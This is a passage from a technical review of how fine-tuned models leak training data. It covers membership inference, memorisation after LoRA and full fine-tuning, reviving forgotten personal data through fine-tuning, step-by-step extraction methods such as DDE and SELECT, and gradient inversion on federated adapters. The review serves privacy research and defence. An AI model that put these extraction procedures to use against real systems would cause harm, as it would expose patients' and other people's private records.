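Real classifiers followed the rule fairly closely. Tobaben and colleagues took ViT-B, an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and trained only a new head on each of several smaller datasets. They ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. A formula based only on the number of classes and examples per class explained 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the advantage at an FPR of 0.1%. At higher FPRs, the fitted exponent was close to the predicted −0.5. The formula also worked reasonably well for a different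 network, but it underestimated leakage from models trained from scratch. Leakage also tended to increase with the number of classes, though less regularly.

The rule depends on the number of examples per class, so a large dataset can still leave some patients exposed. A hospital with 100,000 notes may have only 40 for its rarest diagnosis.

### The most exposed record

Tobaben and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how many examples per class a two-class model would need before LiRA did no better than a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 allows.

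| Whose exposure | Allowed FPR | Highest TPR allowed at ε = 1 | Examples needed per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average record | 10% | 27% | 160 |
| Average record | 1% | 2.7% | 2,700 |
| Average record | 0.1% | 0.27% | 19,000 |
| Most exposed record | 10% | 27% | 7 million |

At the same false positive rate of 10%, protecting the most exposed record takes over 40,000 times as much data as protecting the average one. The 7 million figure is an extrapolation, so it is better read as "far more data than anyone is likely to have" than as a target. Reaching any of these numbers would still not provide a differential privacy guarantee.

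The average TPR can be low even when an attack is very likely to identify a few people. Suppose that at an FPR of 1%, an attack has a 90% chance of identifying each of 10 unusual patients and a 1% chance, no better than guessing, of identifying each of the other 9,990. The average TPR is then 1.09%. In the formula for d(x), the unusual patients are those whose records lie far from the class mean in a direction where other records vary little.

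The simplified model predicts that even these records become safer at the 1/√S rate, but in the experiments they did so more slowly. On PatchCamelyon, the medical image dataset, the advantage at several upper quantiles of exposure fell with exponents between −0.48 and −0.57. For the single most exposed record the exponent was −0.27, which means that halving the advantage takes about 13 times the data instead of the predicted four. This may be partly because the 1/√S rule only holds once d(x) is small. If d(x) is 4 at an FPR of 10%, the attacker's advantage is about 90 points, and quadrupling the data only reduces it to about 66. This explanation would fit the steeper decline (an exponent of −0.35) found for the most exposed record in the largest datasets.

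All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know the other training records. The inverse Hessian attack uses those records, and Bai and colleagues found that it remained strong on large PatchCamelyon sets. The class-mean classifier illustrates why. An attacker who knows m̂ and the other S − 1 records can recover the missing one exactly, however large S is, by multiplying m̂ by S and subtracting the known records. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker with this knowledge.

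More fine-tuning data also seems to reduce leakage in language models that write free text, even though they have no classes. Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 WikiText passages. The AUC of the EZ-MIA attack fell from 0.870 to 0.797 and then to 0.724, which is still much better than guessing.

### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

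The two models at the start of this section also differed in how they were fine-tuned, GPT-2 fully and Llama 2 with LoRA. To separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from that of the model, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models both ways on XSum, a collection of news articles, and ran EZ-MIA on each. The table gives the share of members that EZ-MIA found.

| Model | Full, 1% FPR | LoRA, 1% FPR | Full, 0.1% FPR | LoRA, 0.1% FPR |
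|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

The attack did barely better than guessing against GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA helped less as the models got larger, with the reduction in the attack's true positive rate (at a 1% false positive rate) falling from 55-fold to sixfold.

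The comparison may somewhat understate how much LoRA leaks. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, but practitioners usually set a higher one for LoRA. They also tried only one LoRA configuration (r = 16). The LoRA models may therefore have learned less from their training data, which would be expected to reduce leakage. We can't tell from the leakage figures alone how much of the gap comes from this.

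Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, reduced that problem by training each method to a similar loss on unseen text. Their main subject is differential privacy, but they also adapted Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, without it. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, comparing the LoRA model with its base gave an AUC of 0.51, so an auditor who ran only this test would have called the model safe. RMIA, with one shadow model trained on similar data, reached 0.86 on the same model. RMIA's AUC against LoRA rounded to 1.00 on German Wikipedia text and on each of the four datasets drawn from the same sources as Pythia's pretraining data.

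An AUC that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so the attack must have a true-positive rate of at least 50% even at a false-positive rate of 1%. However, the attacker had major advantages. The shadow model had the same base and training recipe as the target, and its data came from another part of the same dataset. Marek and colleagues also searched over the attack's settings and reported the best result. Few outsiders could do this, but the hospital could when auditing its own model.

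LoRA often reduces leakage, but a low score from one attack doesn't show that a LoRA model is private. Training few parameters also doesn't explain the reduction by itself. Marek and colleagues trained about 1 million parameters with LoRA, 100 million when training only the head, 130 million with prefix tuning and 1 billion with full fine-tuning. On SAMSum, RMIA had an AUC of 1.00 against every method except LoRA, even though head-only training and prefix tuning left most of the model frozen.

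Leakage also depends on where the LoRA matrices go. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, alternates attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on news classification with LoRA in different places, using a higher rank when it covered fewer of them. The best attack had an AUC of 0.765 with LoRA in all the layers, 0.692 with LoRA only in the part of the feed-forward layers that expands the signal, and 0.597 with LoRA only in the attention inputs.

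### Repeated records

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) measured memorisation in text generated by fine-tuned GPT-2 models. They fine-tuned the models on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release, in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA in the attention layers, and training only the last two layers and the head. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and used a plagiarism detector to compare these with the training papers.

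One experiment repeated each paper up to 20 times in the training data. When the smallest GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned on 20 copies of each paper, the detector classed more than half the outputs as paraphrases of training papers. Near-perfect matches began to appear at five copies. With LoRA, or when only the last layers were trained, the paraphrase rate stayed near zero at every number of copies.

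The repetition was extreme, since training lasted 10 epochs and a model given 20 copies of each paper therefore processed it 200 times. Wang and Li also kept the dataset's total size fixed, so that model had only a twentieth as many different papers to learn from. That lack of variety may explain some of the copying. Still, a hospital can easily repeat text by accident, for example when staff paste an earlier note into each new one.

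LoRA's near-zero rate applies to an attacker who gives the model no help. The Yale model, also trained with LoRA, copied far more when the researchers supplied the real openings of patients' notes. Wang and Li say that more advanced extraction attacks might recover more. A model that rarely copies its training data can also still leak membership severely. Training GPT-2's head and two more layers looked harmless in plagiarism tests, but when Marek and colleagues trained only Pythia's head, RMIA identified members almost perfectly.

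### Epochs and overfitting

Leakage grows quickly with each epoch. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on news articles, EZ-MIA found 54.1% of members at 1% FPR after one epoch and 90.2% after three. German, Antebi and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Tab-MIA* when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia tables, using a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen base weights to save memory. The AUC of Min-K%++, which doesn't use the base model, was 0.697 after one epoch, 0.884 after two and 0.977 after three.

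The usual explanation is overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on similar unseen data. Ran and colleagues measured this gap after each of 10 epochs. Attacks improved as the gap widened, and by the tenth epoch the best AUC approached 1.0 for some models. By then, loss on unseen text had fallen and started to rise again, so a developer would have had a reason to stop training earlier.

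Stopping training at the best point for accuracy doesn't prevent leakage, though. Loss on unseen text can still be falling while loss on the training records falls faster, and a developer who tracks only loss on unseen text will see nothing wrong. In the XSum comparison, EZ-MIA found most of the members for fully fine-tuned GPT-2, even though Ilić and colleagues had kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

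### Model size

Larger models usually leak more when the training data and method are the same. German and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on California housing records for three epochs. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.772 against the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.878 against the 8-billion-parameter one. Size also mattered a great deal under full fine-tuning in Ilić and colleagues' XSum results. At 0.1% FPR, their attack found 33.1% of the members for GPT-2 and 96.1% for GPT-2-XL. They concluded that the fine-tuning method matters more than size, and the fully fine-tuned models do look alike at 1% FPR, but at that threshold the attack had already found nearly all the members for the two larger models.

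Model size is a poor predictor of leakage across model families. EZ-MIA found 46.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 6.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both on PubMed medical abstracts with the same LoRA settings.

### Tables

Hospitals keep much of their data in tables, and a language model can only train on a table after someone has turned it into text. *Tab-MIA* is a benchmark for testing whether the choice of text format affects how much a model leaks. It contains five collections of tables, each written in six formats, including HTML, JSON and comma-separated values.

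The format of the training tables made a large difference to some attacks. For Mistral 7B trained on the housing data, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.926 when each value followed its column name ("Age: 30") and 0.506 when the table was in HTML. German and colleagues suggest that HTML's many tags make the model learn less about the values. But HTML isn't a dependable defence, because the same attack reached 0.929 when Mistral 7B was trained on the Wikipedia tables in HTML.

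An attacker may not know which format the developer used. In a test with Gemma-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.87 with the right format and 0.62 to 0.82 with a wrong one. These figures may understate what an attacker could achieve, because none of the three attacks in the benchmark compares the model with its base.

US census records had the lowest AUCs, at no more than 0.715 after three epochs, perhaps because many people share the same values in columns such as education and marital status. However, German and colleagues divided the long census table into blocks of 20 rows and tested whether each block was in the training data. An attacker looking for one patient would have to recognise a single row, which contains much less text.

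## Does an adapted model still reveal its pretraining data?

An adapted model keeps much of what its base model learned, so it might reveal records from the pretraining data as well as the adaptation data. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, ran an early test of this on image classifiers. They pretrained a small network, ResNet20, on photographs of objects such as watches and pianos, then fine-tuned every layer on one of three other image collections. They tried three membership attacks, each with a single shadow model.

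| Model the attacker queries | Data the attacker asks about | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining data | 0.906 |
| Adapted model | Adaptation data | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Adapted model | Pretraining data | 0.495 to 0.528 |

The last row shows that this attack found almost nothing, which is a narrower claim than Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the adapted model does not leak membership of the pretraining data. A model fine-tuned on flowers can answer only with names of flowers, so a photograph of a watch has no correct label. The attacker therefore cannot use the most useful clue, the model's confidence in the right answer, and has to look for traces of membership in the probabilities of unrelated classes. The attack had only one shadow model from which to learn those traces.

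### A stronger attack on the same problem

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, built an attack to infer whether a record was in the pretraining data, with access only to the fine-tuned model. They put shadow models through both pretraining and fine-tuning, then train a classifier to learn how a pretraining record affects all of the fine-tuned model's class probabilities. The attack worked on both image and language models, even when the fine-tuning task had little in common with the pretraining task.

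They also analysed a simplified case that helps explain why a weak attack can fail. Suppose the "model" is only an average. Pretraining gives x̄, the mean of n records, and adaptation gives ȳ, the mean of m records. The adapted model blends them:

μ̂ = α x̄ + (1 − α) ȳ

As in the class-mean classifier of Tobaben and colleagues, the strength of the evidence is one record's contribution divided by the random variation. If μ is the true pretraining mean and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, this is approximately

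d(x) = (α/n) · ‖x − μ‖ / √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m)

Suppose there are 10,000 pretraining records, 100 adaptation records and a record at a distance of 300 from the mean. If the attack targets the pretraining average alone (α = 1), d is 3, and the best possible attack has a TPR of about 75% at an FPR of 1%. If it targets an equal blend (α = ½), d falls to about 0.3 and the TPR to about 2% at the same FPR. The record still influences the blend, but the small adaptation dataset adds so much variation that even the best attack does little better than guessing.

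Abascal and colleagues' attack also worked on models fine-tuned with differential privacy, whose guarantee does not cover the pretraining data. For example, a patient's record may be in a hospital's fine-tuning data while a published report of the same case is in the pretraining data. The guarantee limits how much more fine-tuning can reveal about that patient, but not what the base model already reveals.

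An attacker who wants the pretraining data of a public base model such as Llama 3 can attack the base directly instead of the hospital's version. Chen and colleagues pointed out in their 2020 analysis of transfer learning that anyone who receives a private base model to fine-tune can do the same. Attacks through the adapted model matter most when outsiders can reach only that model. Abascal and colleagues give the example of cloud services that fine-tune a company's private base model for customers who never see the base.

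### Code that survives fine-tuning

Data extraction gives more direct evidence than membership inference, because the tester can see the model reproduce the text. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) tested StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with public pretraining data. The researchers chose 1,000 Java passages that each had more than three duplicates in that data, gave each model the start of each one, and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original exactly. They then fine-tuned the models for three epochs on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test.

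| Model size (parameters) | 100-token prompt: before → after | 250-token prompt: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38.9% → 10.5% | 48.3% → 15.0% |
| 7 billion | 39.5% → 11.6% | 49.8% → 17.8% |
| 15 billion | 45.5% → 15.5% | 54.9% → 23.5% |

Fine-tuning removed more than half of the matches at every model size, but the largest model still completed almost a quarter of the passages when it had the longer prompt. The reduction varied by kind of text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share reproduced fell from 69% to 6% for licence notices and from 76% to 19% for dictionaries and similar blocks of data.

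Some of these matches may be good guesses rather than memorised text, since Java is repetitive. Before fine-tuning, the models could already complete about 2% of the passages that occurred once in the new files, and 25% to 30% of those with more than three duplicates there. The pretraining data may have contained the same stock text. The table's percentages therefore probably overstate memorisation, although the drop after fine-tuning is real.

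The 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch, then rose to 11.0% after the second. Salerno and colleagues had kept the test passages out of the fine-tuning data, so the model had presumably retained many of them, though it may also have become better at guessing Java. A tester who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the model had forgotten nearly all the passages it had memorized.

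Marek and colleagues found much less forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After most kinds of adaptation, it could often still reproduce more than 460 memorised pretraining sequences word for word. After prefix tuning with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, it could reproduce about 430. The sequences probably come from a set of 505 that earlier researchers had extracted from a larger Pythia model. If so, the smaller model may never have memorised all of them, and adaptation may not be the reason for every missing sequence.

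The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is how much adaptation changed each model. When Marek and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia on chat summaries at ε = 8, its loss on GitHub code barely changed, from 1.539 to 1.541. Prefix tuning raised the loss to 1.768, so it may have lowered the count by disrupting the model's predictions in general. Anyone who has the weights can also easily remove the prefix, which restores the original model and everything it had memorised.

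### Bringing forgotten data back

Fine-tuning can also make pretraining data easier to extract. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model for this purpose. The attacker starts with a few real pairs from the pretraining data, such as people's names and email addresses, and writes each pair as a plain sentence. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on these sentences for two or three epochs and asks it for other people's addresses.

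To test this on GPT-2, the researchers first trained the model on personal data, then on Wikipedia articles until it could no longer reproduce that data. This imitates catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it is trained on new material. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 30 real pairs of each kind.

| What the attacker wants | Recovered before the attack | Recovered after the attack |
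|---|---|---|
| All email addresses in the Enron archive | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside Enron's own domain | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in European court cases | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers linked to usernames | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The result in the first row looks large mainly because many Enron email addresses follow from the person's name, so a model that has learned the pattern can guess them. Names can also hint at countries. A username doesn't help a model guess a social security number, so the last row is the best evidence of revived memorization. There, the model recovered about 34 of 1,618 numbers, up from one.

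To find an explanation, Chen, Yan and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2's internal features for the personal data before and after the Wikipedia training. Most layers had largely kept those features, and the last layer had changed most. Fine-tuning on only 0.1% of the pairs brought that layer close to its earlier state, even for pairs not used in the fine-tuning. The model had apparently kept much of the information but could no longer turn it into the right output. Before the Wikipedia training, putting real pairs in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning, but afterwards it worked much less well.

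Chen, Yan and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial fine-tuning services. After fine-tuning on ten pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the correct address for 69.9% of 1,000 people in the Enron archive. Prompts meant to bypass its refusals recovered none. The result combines Enron's own addresses with others, so the share that the model had memorized is unclear. Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 pairs, produced an address 98.2% of the time but never the right one. The researchers suggest that Meta had left the archive out of Llama 2's pretraining data. But even without the archive, Llama 2 should have got some addresses right if they were easy to guess from names. Its failure suggests either that GPT-3.5 had memorized many addresses or that the fine-tuning of Llama 2 had not worked well.

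The attack requires control over the fine-tuning data, which an outsider would not have at the hospital. Memorised data might still return by accident. The partial recovery of the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 fits the same explanation, and nobody in that experiment was trying to revive memorised data.

### Text seen once and text seen many times

Most of these extraction tests used text that was likely to be memorised, so they provide little evidence about the risk to the average pretraining record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured that risk in base models, before any adaptation, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA, generally using 128 shadow models per attack. They drew members and non-members at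 random from the same pool, which avoids a common flaw in tests of pretraining membership.

For models trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. When the amount of data stayed fixed, larger models leaked more. Few real attackers could train so many shadow models, and weaker attacks on similar models would probably do worse. The result is less informative about today's far larger models.

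Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC. Against a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack found fewer members in the two-pass model. Records also tended to be easier to identify if the model had seen them late in training. Both results suggest a higher risk for adaptation data, which come last and which developers often repeat.

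A large corpus protects a typical record for the same reason that more examples per class do. In the simplified average with α = 1, increasing the corpus from 10,000 to 7 million records weakens the evidence by a factor of about 26. A record that appears 100 times contributes 100 times as much, which can more than offset this.

Even a record that an attacker can identify as training data may be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA, a membership inference attack, most strongly marked as training data for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in the training data. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest training record.

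Extraction is much harder than membership inference because the model has to get every token right. Suppose one pass over a record raises the probability of each of 50 tokens from 0.50 to 0.52. A strong membership attack might detect the combined rise, but the chance of generating the whole passage is still only about 6 in a quadrillion. If repetition raises each probability to 0.99, the chance is about 60%.

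Salerno and colleagues could control repetition in their fine-tuning data and saw the same pattern. For the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, fine-tuning raised the share of exact matches by 2.5 percentage points for passages that appeared once, 17.2 for those appearing twice and 32.9 for those appearing three times.

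## Can the fine-tuning data themselves be recovered?

Membership inference needs a record to test, so it can only confirm what the attacker already suspects. Recovering the data is more ambitious, and it can mean three things. Suppose one of the hospital's training notes reads "Ms Okafor, 61, came in on 3 March with chest pain that spread to her left arm." One attacker wants exactly that text. Another would accept a close reconstruction, such as "Ms Smith, 58, came in on 9 May with chest pain that spread to her left arm", which matches 13 of the 17 words but gets the name, age and date wrong. A third wants to train a rival model and doesn't need the note, because a public article about heart attacks may work just as well.

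Success at one of these goals is weak evidence of success at another. The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker can see the adapted model's outputs, its weights or its training updates.

### Why plain queries rarely return exact copies

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of instructions and responses. They sent it 10,000 queries and compared its answers with the responses used in training, and no answer matched exactly. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.146.

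The model had still learned a good deal about those responses. When the researchers gave it the true response up to each point, on 100 of the queries, its first choice for the next token was right 83% of the time.

As with pretraining data, an exact copy requires every token to be correct. At 83% accuracy per token, the chance of getting 25 tokens in a row right is about 1% if errors are independent. One early difference can also change everything the model generates after it, as when the model opens with "Here's" but the training response opened with the first line of a program. Any good language model would guess many of the tokens counted in the 83%, so the figure overstates how much this model retained from its training data.

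### Exploring the answers the model nearly gave

Li, Wang and colleagues used this finding to build an attack called Differentiated Data Extraction (DDE). The attacker knows all or part of an instruction and wants the response that was paired with it in training. DDE looks for the points where the model's answer might have departed from that response.

1. Send the instruction to the adapted model and record the probability of each token in its answer. Mark up to 10 tokens with a probability below a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 0.8.
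2. At each marked token, substitute the model's second choice and let it continue from there. Generate answers from a base model at the same points.
3. Keep two of the adapted model's answers. One is the closest on average to the base model's answers, in case the adapted model learned this example poorly. The other is the furthest on average from the adapted model's other answers, in case it learned the example very well.
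4. If the goal is to train a rival model and part of the instruction is missing, ask the adapted model to fill the gap.

The attacker needs token probabilities, but only for text that the model itself generates, which is less than most membership attacks require. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 8 of 14 commercial services returned these probabilities. They listed OpenAI as returning them and Google and Grok as not doing so. Lu and colleagues reported the reverse the same year, so an attacker would have to check each service. The attacker must also be able to make the model continue from a partial answer.

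For the main tests, the researchers fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 mathematics problems and CodeLlama, a related model for programming, on 3,000 coding tasks. They kept the versions with the lowest validation loss. The table compares DDE with plain querying, with the same number of attempts for each. A "25-token match" means the output contained at least 25 consecutive tokens of the true response.

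| Data, and what the attacker knows | BLEU: plain → DDE | 25-token match: plain → DDE |
|---|---|---|
| Code, whole instruction | 0.651 → 0.676 | 77.4% → 79.5% |
| Code, a quarter of the words | 0.569 → 0.614 | 55.3% → 58.8% |
| Mathematics, whole instruction | 0.390 → 0.445 | 13.0% → 15.1% |
| Mathematics, a quarter of the words | 0.227 → 0.296 | 4.4% → 4.9% |

DDE's gains are consistent but small. The high scores for code are also hard to interpret. If an instruction asks for a stopwatch class that can start, stop and reset, any competent model will write something similar to the training response. The experiments compare ways of questioning the adapted model but include no score for a model that wasn't trained on the data, so they don't separate leakage from competence.

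Recovering an instruction from its response was harder, since a response such as "42" could answer many different questions. Given the whole response, DDE found a 25-token match for 22.3% of the coding instructions and 2.0% of the mathematics ones. The researchers also tested DDE on a model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, which is closer to private text. Given the whole instruction, DDE scored 0.313 on BLEU, compared with 0.210 for plain querying.

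Knowing the true base model helps much less here than in membership inference. In a test with 100 mathematics queries, DDE scored 0.465 using the true base model (Llama 2) and 0.463 using Google's Gemma instead, compared with 0.387 for plain querying.

### Training a rival on the extracted pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained new models on the extracted pairs. On average, models trained on data from DDE scored 9.4% higher on benchmarks, in relative terms, than models trained on data from plain querying. A model trained on 9,000 extracted pairs solved only about 12.5% of a set of school-level mathematics problems. Another solved 14.4% after training on just 3,000 pairs, extracted by an attacker who already had three quarters of each instruction's sentences. The second attacker had recovered less of the original data, so the benchmark score is a poor guide to how much leaked.

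*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that extracted data can train a useful model, using an attack that requires no starting instructions. During fine-tuning, chat models learn a template that puts special markers around each turn. Anyone running an open model can enter only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model will then write a user's question, often followed by an answer. These resemble the examples it was fine-tuned on.

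The researchers used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also published its training data. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, which they had filtered and processed with Gemini 2.5. On most benchmarks, the retrained model scored close to a model trained on the original 939,000 examples. It scored higher on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%) but much lower on a test of following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). Gemini's processing may account for some of the retrained model's performance.

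Whether this counts as recovering the data depends on the measure. For example, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question and correct answer but different wrong options. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for memorisation. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of what the model reproduces. The embedding is the better measure for someone who wants training material, because the problem is just as useful with different wrong options. For the hospital, it could be badly misleading, because the invented note about Ms Smith would probably have an embedding close to that of the real one.

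### A defence that hides uncertainty

Li, Wang and colleagues propose a defence against DDE that hides the points where the model's top token had a low probability. The service picks a random value v between τ and 1, then raises the top token's score until its probability equals v. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and v is 0.90, the new values are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. No token in the answer then has a probability below the attacker's threshold.

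The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same, so answers don't change if the model always picks the most likely token. When it sampled from the probabilities instead, accuracy on a programming test mostly stayed within 3% of its usual level. The provider has to guess the attacker's τ, which Li, Wang and colleagues think it could do from the unusual pattern of queries. They also acknowledge that an attacker could estimate the probabilities by requesting the next token many times, at a much higher cost.

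At best, the defence removes DDE's advantage over plain querying, which uses no probabilities and does nearly as well as DDE.

### Working back from the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for data that would have caused the same change. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* does this with an algorithm called SELECT, which chooses from a pool of public texts. It doesn't try to write the training texts, because text comes in discrete tokens and can't be adjusted a little at a time as an image can.

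Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and θ_f the adapted model's. Let u(x) be the small change in weights that one training step on text x would cause. SELECT looks for a set S of public texts whose combined step

Σ u(x), summed over x in S

points in the same direction as θ_f − θ₀.

1. Collect public texts. If the adapted model is a classifier, use it to label them.
2. Compute u(x) for each text, using only the model's last layer to save time. Do this at θ₀ and at several points on the straight line from θ₀ to θ_f, which stand in for the intermediate stages of training.
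3. Compress each result to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors.
4. Build S one text at a time, always adding the text that brings the combined step closest to the target direction.

The last step matters because the texts that match best individually tend to be alike. A model trained on those texts to sort news into four topics was right 48.0% of the time, less often than one trained on randomly chosen texts.

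In the main tests, the adapted model was a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of a new model trained on each set.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
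| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random passages and training on the true data for news, but only a third for film reviews. Much of the accuracy also comes from the labels. Training on random passages with the adapted model's labels gave 65.6% accuracy on the news task, where guessing gives 25%. To that extent, the attacker is copying the model's function without recovering anything about its data.

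For models that write free text, the measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, random texts gave 3.31, SELECT 2.30 and the true data 2.01. With the 1-billion-parameter version, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63 without using the weight difference.

The selected texts were useful but not much like the training data. On the news task, the distance between their embeddings and those of the training data was 1.07 for SELECT, compared with 1.11 for random passages and 0.685 for true training examples. A model can evidently learn to classify news from suitable Wikipedia passages, none of which reveals an article from the private set.

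SELECT can find a training record only if the record is in the public pool. When the researchers mixed real training examples into the pool, accuracy and similarity both rose as the share of those examples increased. The method could help someone who suspects that a company trained on a particular public dataset, but it wouldn't recover a note that exists only on a hospital's computers.

The attack assumes the attacker knows how the developer trained the model, including the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). A wrong guess about the optimiser did little harm in the tests. LoRA could be a bigger obstacle, because if it leaves the last layer frozen, that layer's weights are the same before and after fine-tuning, and SELECT would have to use other layers.

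### What adapter gradients reveal

Hospitals can use federated learning to train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital computes an update from its own notes and sends only that update to a central server. The server's operator may follow the rules and still try to work out the notes' contents from the updates.

A simple layer shows why this can succeed. Suppose one unit in the layer multiplies its input vector x by weights w and adds a bias b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output, then

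gradient for w = g · x, and gradient for b = g

Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x is (2, 5) and g is 0.3, the hospital sends (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, and the server divides to get (2, 5). When a batch contains many tokens, each unit's ratio is a mixture of several inputs. But different units give different mixtures, and together they define a subspace that contains the true inputs.

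In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this against bottleneck adapters, which are small trainable modules placed between the frozen layers. These modules compress the signal into fewer numbers and then expand it. The server has the base model, so it can compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keep the tokens whose vectors lie in the subspace. This gives an unordered bag of words. The attack then builds sentences from the bag, discards those that fail checks of grammar and meaning, and tests the rest against the gradients of an adapter deeper in the network.

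The researchers scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, the percentages of the original's words and word pairs that appear in the reconstruction. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, both scores were 100 on all three datasets, even with batches of 128 sentences. For GPT-2 Large, both stayed at or near 100 for batches of up to 32 sentences. With 64 sentences, they fell to zero on two datasets of film reviews but remained at 100 on the third, which contains sentences from linguistics.

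An adapter whose narrowest layer has m units can reveal at most m distinct tokens, which probably explains the sudden failure. Chen, Luo and colleagues at first suggest that GPT-2 was harder to attack because it processes text in one direction only, but Qwen, which has a wider adapter, also does this. Most tests used adapters half as wide as the model's internal vectors, and narrower adapters leaked less. A batch of long clinical notes would reach the limit much sooner than a batch of single sentences.

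The attack doesn't apply directly to LoRA, which has no bias to divide by, but LoRA's gradients also contain mixtures of the inputs. The gradient for the matrix A has r rows, so it can reveal at most r independent directions. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that tests tokens against the subspace these directions span. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, r = 256 and a batch of four film reviews, it recovered about 95% of the words and word pairs. The researchers first trained the model for three epochs because B starts at zero, which leaves little information in A's early gradients.

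As Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad*, this attack works only if the whole batch contains no more than r tokens, and r is usually between 1 and 64. At r = 64, the rank of the Yale model, the batch can hold only a few sentences of a single note. A server can avoid this limit by tampering with the base model beforehand.

Full fine-tuning gives the server more information. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's own attention weights. They recovered text from batches of one to eight 16-token sequences, with ROUGE-1 scores between 92 and 99. DAGER scored almost as high, but its score dropped to zero when the researchers added noise to the gradients. At a noise level that barely affected the model's usefulness, TIGER still scored 71 for a single sequence and 19 for a batch of eight. A small amount of noise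 may therefore stop one attack but not another.

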